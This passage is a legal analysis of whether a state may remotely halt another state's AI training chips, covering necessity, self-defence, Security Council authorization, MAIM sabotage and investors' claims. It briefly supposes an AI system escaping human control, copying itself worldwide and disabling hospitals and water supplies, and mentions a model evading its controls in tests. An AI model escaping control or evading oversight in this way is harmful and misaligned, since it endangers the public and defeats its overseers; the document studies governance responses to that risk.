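If State B lawfully withdrew from the AI treaty and has met its other international obligations, State A cannot take countermeasures. It needs a justification based on danger rather than wrongdoing, and international law has two: necessity and self-defence.

Suppose State B, a year after leaving, plans to start training a powerful AI system in ten days on the 60,000 chips its company owns. The run will take 90 days. State A has asked experts how likely it is that the new system will escape human control and cause a global catastrophe. Some say 30%, others 5% and others 0.1%. State A wants to send a command that halts the chips.

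### The conditions for necessity

Under Article 25 of the ILC Articles, a state may plead necessity only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The act protects an *essential interest*.
2. A *grave and imminent peril* threatens that interest.
3. The act is the *only way* to protect it.
4. The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states whose rights it breaches, or of the international community as a whole.
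5. The obligation does not itself rule out the plea.
6. The state making the plea has not contributed to the situation.

The leading case on necessity is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), in which Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia on the Danube because it feared for the environment. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. It accepted that customary law allows such a plea in exceptional cases, but said that the state making it is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met.

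State A could easily show an essential interest. The interest need not concern the state's survival, and the court readily found that Hungary had one in its natural environment. Protecting a whole population from catastrophe is a stronger case. The remaining conditions are much harder to meet.

### Whether an uncertain catastrophe is imminent

Hungary predicted slow damage to groundwater and wildlife, and a threat to Budapest's drinking water. The court held that fear of a possible peril is not enough, because a state has to establish the peril at the time it acts. A distant peril can still be imminent if it is already "certain and inevitable". Most of the harm Hungary feared was distant and uncertain, so the plea failed.

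This ruling helps State A with the peril's distance in time but not with its uncertainty. If experts could show that the run would certainly produce an uncontrollable system three years from now, the peril would be imminent today, but State A's experts disagree about whether it will happen. The court did not decide whose scientists were right about the Danube. It cited a 1989 report in which a committee of Hungary's own academy of sciences called for at least five years of monitoring before anyone made a trustworthy forecast. State B would likewise cite the experts who put the probability at 0.1%.

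State A's best reply is that a peril is a risk, which is how the court itself distinguished peril from actual damage. On this reading, State A has to prove only the risk, and a 5% chance of catastrophe can be a well-established risk. The wording of the judgment weighs against this reading, since the court asked whether the *realization* of a far-off peril was certain. The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary is slightly more favourable to State A, because it accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

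Article 25 makes gravity and imminence separate conditions, so the size of a disaster cannot make up for weak proof that it is coming. State A might still argue from expected deaths, multiplying the probability of the catastrophe by its harm. If the catastrophe could kill 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance means 8 million expected deaths, and a 30% chance means 2.4 billion. Many people would think it reckless to ignore either number. But if expected deaths were enough to establish necessity, a state could escape almost any obligation by describing a terrible enough disaster.

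Published estimates of AI risk would not give State A the evidence it needs, because they concern advanced AI in general, over many years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* collects several. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task. State A needs evidence about one run by one company, such as tests in which the company's previous model evaded its controls.

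### The only way, and the remaining conditions

The court was strict about alternatives. Hungary could have put gravel back into the riverbed or purified river water for Budapest, and the higher cost of purification did not matter. For State A, the obvious alternative is to stop renewing licences, which would stop all 60,000 chips within 30 days, when the run would be 20 days old and less than a quarter complete. If State A has no duty to renew, letting the licences lapse breaches no obligation, so a disabling command is not the only way to avert the danger unless the system could become dangerous in those first 20 days.

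State A would also have to consider halting part of the cluster, asking State B to admit inspectors, and working through other governments or international bodies. If State B owns 900,000 other chips that could take over the run, the plea fails because the shutdown would not protect State A.

Halting chips that only train new models would probably not seriously impair an essential interest of State B. Halting all 100,000 chips, including those that hospitals and banks rely on, might do so. State A can argue that the shutdown also protects State B's people, who face the same catastrophe. State B's government, which has chosen to permit the training run, would reject that argument, and a court would assess it independently.

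A treaty can exclude the plea of necessity, for example by setting an emergency procedure that the parties must follow instead. If State A and State B had agreed that only an arbitrator could order a shutdown after withdrawal, State A could hardly bypass the arbitrator by pleading necessity.

State A may have contributed to the peril. The court held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity in any event, because it had helped to bring the situation about. According to the Commission, the contribution has to be substantial. State A let its vendor sell State B the chips, which may not meet that standard. Its case is weaker if its own companies are racing to train the same kind of system. Allowing this at home would also make it harder for State A to prove that the same activity abroad is an intolerable peril.

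### Two tribunals and one crisis in Argentina

Two arbitration awards show that the outcome can depend on who applies these conditions. In late 2001 Argentina's economy collapsed. Unemployment reached almost 25%, people rioted and looted, and dozens died. The government stopped calculating gas companies' tariffs in dollars and stopped raising them with US inflation. American investors brought claims under Argentina's investment treaty with the United States.

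In 2005 the tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* rejected Argentina's plea of necessity. It thought the economic crisis was severe but not a total collapse, that Argentina had other options, and that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. It awarded CMS $133.2 million, according to IISD, a think tank that follows investment disputes. In October 2006 the tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* excused the same measures for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration* (Reinisch 2006) comments on how far the second tribunal departed from the first.

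The tribunals differed most clearly over the "only way" requirement. The *LG&E* tribunal accepted that a state may have several possible responses to a crisis and still be justified in choosing one of them. That approach would help State A a great deal, but it is hard to reconcile with *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, where the availability of alternatives such as gravel and water treatment counted against Hungary's plea of necessity. The *LG&E* tribunal also expected the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. *International Investment Law and the Host State's Power to Handle Economic Crises* criticizes the tribunal for misplacing the burden of proof.

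Part of the disagreement came from the treaty, which had its own clause for measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. The *LG&E* tribunal relied mainly on that clause and used Article 25 as support. *The interpretation of necessity clauses in bilateral investment treaties* explains that the committees that later reviewed *CMS* and another Argentine award, *Sempra*, held that tribunals should not use Article 25 to define what the treaty clause requires. State A may therefore do better with a security exception in a trade or investment treaty than with the general plea of necessity, though the exception excuses only breaches of that treaty, not a breach of State B's sovereignty.

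### Why necessity cannot excuse force

State A could not plead necessity for a use of force even if it met every condition, because the core of the ban on force is a peremptory norm. The necessity article in the Commission's 1980 draft, which the court applied to Hungary, excluded breaches of such norms.

The structure of the UN Charter gives a further reason to reject necessity as a justification for force. The Charter bans force and sets its own exceptions, self-defence and authorization by the Security Council. If necessity were another exception, a state that failed the test for self-defence could plead necessity on the same facts. Belgium pleaded necessity for NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, but the ICJ dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the argument.

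Necessity could therefore excuse a revocation or a temporary halt, but not the destruction of 60,000 chips if that counts as force. Necessity also suits temporary measures better, because the excuse lasts only as long as the peril. In March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and the British government bombed it to burn the remaining oil. No state protested, and the Commission cites the bombing as an example of necessity. But by then salvage had failed and oil was spreading, and the wreck was not on another state's territory.

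A state that successfully pleads necessity may still owe compensation. Hungary accepted that necessity would not release it from compensating its partner. The tribunals in the Argentine cases also disagreed on this point. The *CMS* tribunal thought that Argentina would have had to pay even if its plea had succeeded, while the *LG&E* tribunal left the investors to bear their losses during the emergency.

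### Self-defence before, during and after an attack

State A's other option is self-defence, which can justify force but requires an armed attack. Its availability depends heavily on timing, as Roscini (2026) explains in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*:

| When State A acts | Is self-defence available? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| During an attack | Yes, without dispute | State B's AI system is wrecking State A's power stations |
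| Between attacks in one campaign | Generally accepted | It has wrecked two and is moving on to a third |
| Just before an attack | Disputed | State B has ordered the system to strike tonight |
| When an attack is merely possible | No | State B is training a system that could strike in a year or two |

The usual test for acting in self-defence just before an attack dates from December 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, told Britain that it had to show an instant and overwhelming need for self-defence, leaving "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

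Lawyers still disagree about whether the right of anticipatory self-defence survived the UN Charter, since Article 51 speaks of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), sets out the two positions. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, thinks Article 51 excludes preventive force. Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, thought it absurd to make a state wait for a first strike that might be decisive. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 accepts the *Caroline* standard for cyber attacks. Roscini regards the question as open but insists that, if the right exists, it covers only an attack that is unavoidable and so close that the state has no time to try anything else.

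Some governments apply a looser idea of imminence. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles in 2012 on self-defence against armed groups. Under these principles, imminence depends on all the circumstances, including how immediate and probable the attack is, how much damage it would do, and whether the defending state will have another chance to act effectively with less harm to others. The state need not know exactly where the attack will happen or what form it will take. The British Attorney General endorsed these factors in 2017.

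Bethlehem's approach, unlike Article 25, treats very large potential harm and a shrinking opportunity to prevent it as reasons in favour of acting. State A could rely on both if it had evidence that State B was planning an attack. It would still have to show that the expected event is an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one.

### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

Governments have already justified bombing nuclear sites by arguing that they had to act before it was too late. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq meant to make nuclear weapons and that bombing the reactor after it started up would have spread radiation over the city. In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously and strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

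The resolution does not settle whether a state may ever use force before it is attacked. The British ambassador said that Israel had faced no instant or overwhelming necessity, which implies that such a necessity would have mattered. The American ambassador objected mainly that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. But no member of the Council accepted that Israel could attack a reactor because it might one day contribute to a bomb.

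On 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and other targets, and nine days later US aircraft struck three of the sites. Israel argued that Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon that would threaten Israel's existence, and that the two states were already in an armed conflict. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said during the fighting that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

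Governments disagreed much more than they had over Osirak. China, Russia and a group of 21 mostly Arab and Muslim states condemned Israel's attack, and the BRICS countries later called the strikes a violation of international law. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. NATO's secretary general denied that the American strikes were unlawful, while President Macron of France said they had no legal basis, although he shared their aim. The Security Council adopted no condemnation, but the United States could have vetoed one.

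State A could cite the G7 statement as a sign that attitudes have shifted since 1981, but it is weak evidence for a new rule because the G7 did not say that a state may bomb a programme that might later produce a weapon. Israel did not rely only on that theory, since it also claimed that a conflict was already under way. Roscini, writing after the strikes, still finds no basis for preventive self-defence in the Charter or in general state practice.

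The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. President Trump had said that the earlier American strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites, which made it harder to argue eight months later that the nuclear programme was an imminent threat. Chip shutdowns could also lead to repeated attacks. If a shutdown only delays an AI programme, a state that accepts the closing-window argument once may end up making it every year.

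### Whether building a dangerous AI system is an armed attack

Training a model takes place inside State B and uses no force against anyone. If State B plans to use the finished system as a weapon, the training resembles building a missile, and states may build missiles unless they have agreed not to. The ICJ said in *Nicaragua* that no general rule limits a state's armaments. State B accepted a limit on AI only while it belonged to the treaty.

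State A may fear an accident more than a deliberate attack by State B. If the system escaped, copied itself to computers around the world and disabled State A's hospitals and water supply, the scale and effects would match those of an armed attack, but it is unclear who the attacker would be.

State A might claim that State B was responsible for the attack. If State B's army was running the system, a court would probably treat what the system did as the army's conduct, as it would with other military equipment, even though nobody ordered the damage. If a private company was running it, State A would have to show that State B had instructed or controlled the operation, which would be difficult because an escaped system is by definition beyond anyone's control. Intention is a further problem, because the ICJ's 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms considered whether a mine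 had been laid with the specific aim of harming American ships. A state whose own experiment went wrong would have had no such aim.

State A might instead treat the system itself as an attacker, like an armed group. The United States, the United Kingdom and others claim a right of self-defence against armed groups abroad when the state where they operate is unwilling or unable to stop them. Other governments reject that doctrine, and nobody has tested it on an attacker that is neither a person nor an organization of people. If governments extended it to AI systems, State A's case would be weakest before the training run began and strongest once the system had done harm and State B had refused to shut down the chips running it.

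The third possibility is that nobody has attacked State A, just as a foreign reactor leaking radiation across the border is not an attack. State A would then have to rely on necessity again, which does not require an attacker but does not justify force.

### A shutdown that is not force

State A does not need to claim self-defence for a shutdown that falls below the threshold of force. If a temporary shutdown breaches State B's sovereignty, State A could try to excuse it on other grounds, including necessity.

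Roscini notes the legal scholar Russell Buchan's suggestion that self-defence can also justify measures that involve no force. On that view, if State B were bombing State A, State A could halt State B's chips without having to show, as it would for a countermeasure, that the halt was reversible as far as possible. The argument would not help against the training run, because State A would still have to show an armed attack.

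Claiming self-defence unnecessarily could harm State A. Article 51 requires a state to report measures taken in self-defence to the Security Council immediately. If State A reported a halt of civilian chips as self-defence, it would be publicly claiming to be responding to an armed attack, and State B might take the halt for the start of a war.

### Protective actions under Article XII of the draft agreement

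Article XII of the *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies directly on Article 51, declaring that the development of superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party and that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the threat. Any party may act if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits or "imminently intends" to do so.

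The article's conditions resemble those of the ordinary law of self-defence. Protective actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, a party should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish the action's purpose, targets and conditions for ending, and it must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is gone. The Executive Council reviews each action, but the article does not require its prior approval.

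The main objection is that the *Caroline* test requires an imminent attack, while Article XII requires an imminent activity that might eventually lead to harm. The treaty's limits are also deliberately cautious. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By the draft's estimate, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about four times as many. A company in State B could break that limit by repeating a run that other companies completed without disaster. Article XII does require that the activity aim at superintelligence, but each party would judge that for itself before acting.

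The notes to the article cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran, Stuxnet, and the disarmament of Iraq after 1991 as precedents. These show what governments have been willing to do, but they are poor evidence of a right to do it. Many states called the strikes on Iran unlawful, no government publicly defended Stuxnet as self-defence, and the inspectors in Iraq had a mandate from the Security Council.

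The parties could reply that they are agreeing among themselves on what Article 51 means for a new danger. An agreement among nearly all UN members would carry real weight in interpreting the Charter. A smaller coalition could not change the Charter for others, and its members' Charter obligations would prevail over the treaty under Article 103. Against State B, which has left the treaty, the provision gives State A little more than its partners' promise not to object.

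The draft would be better if it kept remote shutdowns out of Article XII. Article VII already lets the Executive Council disable members' chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. This power does not depend on an armed attack, because the members have agreed to it. Under Article XII, a shutdown would count as a cyber operation or a "physical disablement", on the same list as military strikes. Including a reversible shutdown on that list would encourage State B to treat it as force.

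### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a related proposal that needs no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals will sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A rival that controlled superintelligence could overpower everyone else, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so other states have reason to act in either case. They could begin with covert operations that spoil training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation, and they want to stabilize it by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities.

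MAIM's prediction about how governments will behave does not depend on international law. Using MAIM to justify sabotage, however, conflicts with the rule against preventive force, because the sabotage would come before any attack is imminent. Nuclear deterrence is different because a state promises to respond to an attack, namely a nuclear strike, whereas under MAIM it responds to research.

Supporters might cite the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges could not decide whether using such weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. A state facing a rival's superintelligence might claim that its survival was at stake too. But the court was discussing which weapons a state may use in self-defence, and it did not say that a threat to survival removes the need for an armed attack.

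Announcing the steps of escalation can itself be unlawful, because a threat to bomb a data centre is unlawful whenever the bombing would be. Threatening to let chip licences lapse does not raise this problem, so built-in licences could give MAIM a lower step of escalation that is much easier to defend legally, although only against states that use the licensed chips.

Sabotage may also cause a shorter delay than MAIM assumes. A state that loses data centres can build new ones, and can give its surviving chips to its leading laboratory, which might end up with more computing power than it had before. Attacks on the chip supply chain would do the most damage early, before most of the chips exist, but that is also when evidence of danger is weakest and an attack by State B could not plausibly be called imminent. By the time State A could make a credible legal case for acting, State B might already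 have most of the chips it needs.

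## Authorization by the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council can authorize a shutdown even if State B has broken no rule. It may act against a state whenever it finds a threat to the peace, whereas self-defence requires an armed attack and necessity requires a grave and imminent peril. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

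### The steps in the Charter

The Council would go through the following steps, mostly under Chapter VII of the Charter:

1. It finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39).
2. It chooses measures that do not involve armed force (Article 41) or, if it thinks these would be inadequate, military action (Article 42).
3. If it *decides* on a measure, rather than recommending it, all UN members must carry it out (Article 25).
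4. Their obligations under the Charter, including this one, prevail over their obligations under any other treaty (Article 103).

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In its 1995 *Tadić* decision, the Yugoslavia tribunal described the Security Council's finding that a threat exists as largely a political judgement, though one that must stay within the UN's purposes. The threat need not be military. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace and security.

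The Council has never found that training an AI model is a threat to the peace under Article 39, and *Aware but Unwired*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls the implications of AI for that article "underdeveloped". The easiest argument for such a finding would be based on weapons proliferation. In a resolution on North Korea, the UN Security Council (2009) reaffirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". A model that could teach people to make such weapons fits that finding better than a model that might escape human control.

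In 1992 the Council ordered Libya to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that a 1971 aviation treaty let it try them itself. The ICJ refused Libya interim protection because, at first sight, the duty to obey the Council prevailed over the treaty. State B would likewise have trouble relying on a trade or friendship treaty to challenge a shutdown the Council had ordered. GATT's security exception also covers action that members take under their UN Charter obligations to maintain peace.

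A Security Council order protects State A better than an authorization, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives priority to obligations. In 2007, British judges held that a Council authorization to detain people in Iraq also prevailed over a human-rights treaty. But in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain in the same case, partly because the Council had not obliged it to detain anyone.

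### Which article covers a remote shutdown

Article 41 of the UN Charter covers letting a chip's licence lapse, since refusing to renew it is a kind of embargo. The Council's sanctions on North Korea already forbid states to provide services related to the "use" of certain weapons and nuclear items. A similarly worded ban for AI chips would probably stop licence renewals even if it didn't mention them.

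A command that halts chips is harder to classify. Article 41 mentions the interruption of communications, but governments normally do this by cutting their own links with the target state, and disabling a machine inside that state goes further. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, American officials considered jamming a radio station that was inciting the killers, but rejected the idea partly because of its cost and international broadcasting law. The Council never authorized jamming the station.

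Article 41 can still cover a reversible halt, because the measures it lists are only examples. The Yugoslavia tribunal relied on this when it held that the Council could create a criminal court under Article 41, which does not mention courts. But a general embargo does not necessarily permit State A to send commands into State B.

If destroying the chips counts as force, State A needs authority of the kind described in Article 42. The Council usually gives it by authorizing states to use "all necessary means", as it did in 1990 to expel Iraqi forces from Kuwait. That wording would cover a shutdown, but also many other actions. In 2011 the Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya, and Russia and China later complained that NATO had used this authorization to help overthrow the government.

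### Iraq, North Korea and leaving a treaty

The Council could also order State B to give up the chips. In Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991 after the Gulf War, it decided that Iraq must accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Inspectors supervised the work, and the Council set similar terms for Iraq's nuclear material. "Rendering harmless" would describe disabling a chip quite well. However, Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept the resolution as a condition of the ceasefire.

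North Korea is the closest precedent for State B because it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Council imposed no sanctions at the time. In October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council adopted Resolution 1718. In it, the Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, and decided that it must abandon its nuclear weapons and comply strictly with the NPT's obligations. Leaving a treaty therefore does not stop the Council from imposing similar limits under the Charter. If State B regained the freedom to train large models by withdrawing from a treaty, it could lose that freedom again by a Council vote.

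The Council took almost four years to act, and its action did not change North Korea's policy. In 2009 it again demanded that North Korea "immediately retract" its withdrawal, according to the UN Security Council's *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*. North Korea has since tested more weapons.

In September 2009 the Council tried to prepare for the next withdrawal from the NPT by adopting Resolution 1887 (text in United Nations, *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts*, 2009). It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve a right to recover nuclear material, and urged them to require continued safeguards on anything they had already supplied. The White House said these provisions were meant to deter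 withdrawal.

A resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1887 would encourage chip sellers to write licence terms that survive withdrawal, but it would not authorize a shutdown. Resolution 1887 uses the language of recommendation, such as "encourages" and "urges". It also does not invoke Chapter VII, though that alone does not settle whether it is binding, because the ICJ held in its 1971 Namibia opinion that this depends largely on a resolution's wording.

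### Wording for a shutdown

Suppose State B has begun the 90-day training run on the 60,000 chips its company owns, and the Council agrees to stop it. After finding a threat to the peace, it could adopt this paragraph:

> *Acting* under Chapter VII of the Charter, and taking measures under its Article 41, *decides* that for 120 days all States shall prevent the renewal of licences for the AI chips listed in the annex; *authorizes* State A to halt those chips with remote commands that a new licence can fully reverse; and *decides* that these measures shall end sooner if the inspectors report that the training run has stopped and its model is under seal.

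Under this paragraph, State A could halt only the chips listed in the annex, not the other 40,000. Because the halt must be reversible, State A also could not destroy the signing keys. If the company moved its run to unlisted chips, the Council would have to amend the annex. It could leave that to a committee, but its sanctions committees work by consensus, so any of the fifteen members could block the change. A broader annex would avoid the delay but would endanger hospitals and banks.

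The duration of the authorization determines who benefits from the veto. A permanent member that supports State B can end a shutdown authorized for 120 days by vetoing its renewal, while one hostile to State B can prolong a shutdown with no time limit by vetoing its repeal. The trade sanctions on Iraq, which had no end date, lasted from 1990 until 2003.

The end condition relies on inspectors, and if State B refused to admit them, the shutdown would run its full 120 days. With a vaguer condition, the authorization could last longer than its purpose required. In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches of Resolution 687 had revived the 1990 authorization to use force, and they invaded without a new authorization. Many governments rejected that argument. The Council could guard against a similar claim about chips by adding that the paragraph does not authorize force.

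### Courts and the people affected

Domestic and regional courts can obstruct a Council measure even though it binds every government. In 2001 the Council's sanctions committee on al-Qaeda listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. The EU's highest court annulled the freeze on his assets in 2008 because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The judges reviewed only the European law that implemented the Council's resolution, not the resolution itself.

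The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in 2016 in *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland*. The Council had listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi as the finance chief of Saddam Hussein's intelligence services, and the Swiss courts refused to examine whether he belonged on the list. The European Court found that this denied him a fair hearing, and that Switzerland should have let its courts check whether the listing was arbitrary because the resolution did not expressly exclude judicial review.

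If the annex listed one company's chips, a European vendor's government would therefore have to let that company contest the listing in court. A ban on all dealings with State B would be harder to challenge. In 1993 Ireland impounded an aircraft that a Turkish airline had leased from the Yugoslav state carrier, under the Council's sanctions on Yugoslavia. The airline had done nothing wrong, but it lost in both European courts. A cloud company from State C that had rented State B's chips might also lose.

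### What the Council has done on AI

The Council has so far treated AI mainly as a subject for debate. Britain convened the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced that South Korea's president would chair another debate in September 2025.

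On 23 September 2026, France convened the first Security Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity (Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems*). Altman asked for common standards and rapid incident reporting. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems to verify what frontier models can do (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

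France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which would bring it within the Council's responsibilities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, replied that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). China was more open to international cooperation but criticized countries that use a monopoly to keep their technological lead, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. A shutdown controlled by an American vendor would be an obvious target for that criticism.

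The meeting produced no international agreement or common limit on the pace of AI development (Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*). When the Council debated new technology again on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, a statement backed by four countries was worded cautiously because of disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

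### The veto

The United States and China are the most likely parties to a treaty on advanced AI, and both have a veto in the Security Council. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on measures under Chapter VII. If State B were the United States or China, the Council could therefore authorize a shutdown only if State B voted for it or abstained.

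A permanent member can also use its veto to protect other states. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although the sanctions continued. The Council is therefore useful to a state that wants to disable another's chips mainly if the target is a smaller state without a permanent member on its side.

### Authorizing a shutdown in advance

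The Council could authorize a shutdown when the treaty is signed, before any state has left it. It did something similar with Iran in Resolution 2231 of July 2015, which endorsed a nuclear deal and lifted the Council's sanctions, but allowed any participant in the deal to report that Iran was seriously failing to comply. Under this mechanism, which became known as *snapback*, the old sanctions would return 30 days after such a report unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would help restore the sanctions instead of protecting Iran.

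On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany told the Security Council that Iran was violating the 2015 nuclear deal. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won only four a week later. The sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China called their return void, arguing that the three European states had broken the deal themselves and had skipped its procedure for disputes. In October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. The Europeans had the stronger case on the wording, since the resolution required only a participant's notice and the passage of 30 days. But the sanctions are much easier to evade when two permanent members do not recognize them.

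The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. An AI treaty would also have to specify who may trigger a shutdown and on what evidence.

Snapback could legally work even against a permanent member. If China and the United States both voted for a resolution under which licences stop 30 days after a valid report, neither could later veto the shutdown of its own chips. Whichever of them left the treaty could propose cancelling the measure, but the other could veto the proposal. The Council would still need to find a threat to the peace when it adopted the resolution, perhaps by declaring that training above the treaty's limit without inspection is one. It has made similar general findings about terrorism and weapons proliferation, although some lawyers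 object that it was then legislating rather than responding to a crisis.

The hard part would be getting both China and the United States to vote for such an authorization. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy, under which no state could use the veto to escape punishment for violations. The Soviet Union objected, partly for that reason, and the plan failed. China and the United States would each have to accept in advance that a rival could disable its chips, even if its government objected at the time.

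### A promise not to veto, and the General Assembly

The parties could instead promise in the treaty not to veto measures against a state that leaves. This promise could bind them towards one another, but it could not change the Council's voting rules. If China broke it by vetoing a resolution, China might be responsible for breaching the treaty, but the resolution would still fail. China's promise would also end if it withdrew from the treaty, unless the treaty provided otherwise.

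The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, can discuss a threat when a veto has kept the Council from addressing it, but it can only recommend action. The day after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia vetoed a Council resolution demanding that it withdraw. The Assembly made the same demand on 2 March by 141 votes to 5, but Russia did not withdraw.

A General Assembly recommendation would not give State A's obligations priority under Article 103 or excuse a disabling command that breached State B's sovereignty. It would be more useful if State A wanted to let the chips' licences lapse, because a recommendation that all states stop renewing licences in State B would make it easier for State A to persuade the other key-holders to refuse too.

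## Claims by the owners of disabled chips

The rules on force, intervention and sovereignty protect states, but the companies that own the chips would bear most of the financial loss. The two owners, State B's company with 60,000 chips and State C's with 40,000, would probably turn first to investment treaties, in which states promise to treat one another's investors fairly and to pay for any property they expropriate. Most of these treaties let an investor take the *host state*, the state that received the investment, to arbitration without help from its own government. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank, administers many of the cases.

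Most such claims against State A would fail before the arbitrators considered whether the shutdown was justified.

### Property in the wrong country

An investment treaty normally protects only investments in the territory of the state that the investor is suing, but the owners would be suing State A over chips in State B.

In 2005, irrigation districts and farmers in Texas brought a claim against Mexico under NAFTA, the trade agreement then in force between the United States, Canada and Mexico. They said that Mexico had held back water from tributaries of the Rio Grande that a 1944 treaty had allotted to the United States, and that they owned rights to that water while it was still in Mexico. NAFTA's investment chapter covered "investments of investors of another Party in the territory of the Party". The ICSID tribunal in *Bayview Irrigation District and others v. United Mexican States*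 (2007) accepted that the Texans had substantial investments in Texas, including their network for distributing the water, but found that they had none in Mexico. It also held that a business does not become an investor in another country by depending on goods from there. A data centre in State B depends on signed messages from State A much as the Texan farms depended on Mexican water.

Canadian cattle farmers also failed with a claim under NAFTA. The United States closed its border to their cattle in 2003, after Canada found a case of mad cow disease in Alberta. According to The Western Producer, 109 farm families and livestock businesses sought $235 million. They argued that the North American cattle industry was a single integrated market, so an investment in Alberta was an investment in the whole free-trade area. In 2008 the tribunal ruled that it had no jurisdiction, because the farmers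 neither had nor sought investments in the United States. A cloud company with data centres in several countries could make the same argument about computing. It would probably fail too, because most investment treaties contain a similar territorial limit, although arbitrators do not have to follow earlier awards.

Tribunals have sometimes treated land beyond a state's recognized borders as its territory. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, several tribunals let Ukrainian companies sue Russia over property they lost there, because Russia controlled the peninsula and claimed it as Russian soil. Those cases differ from remote disabling, in which State A can stop a chip in State B but neither governs nor claims any land there.

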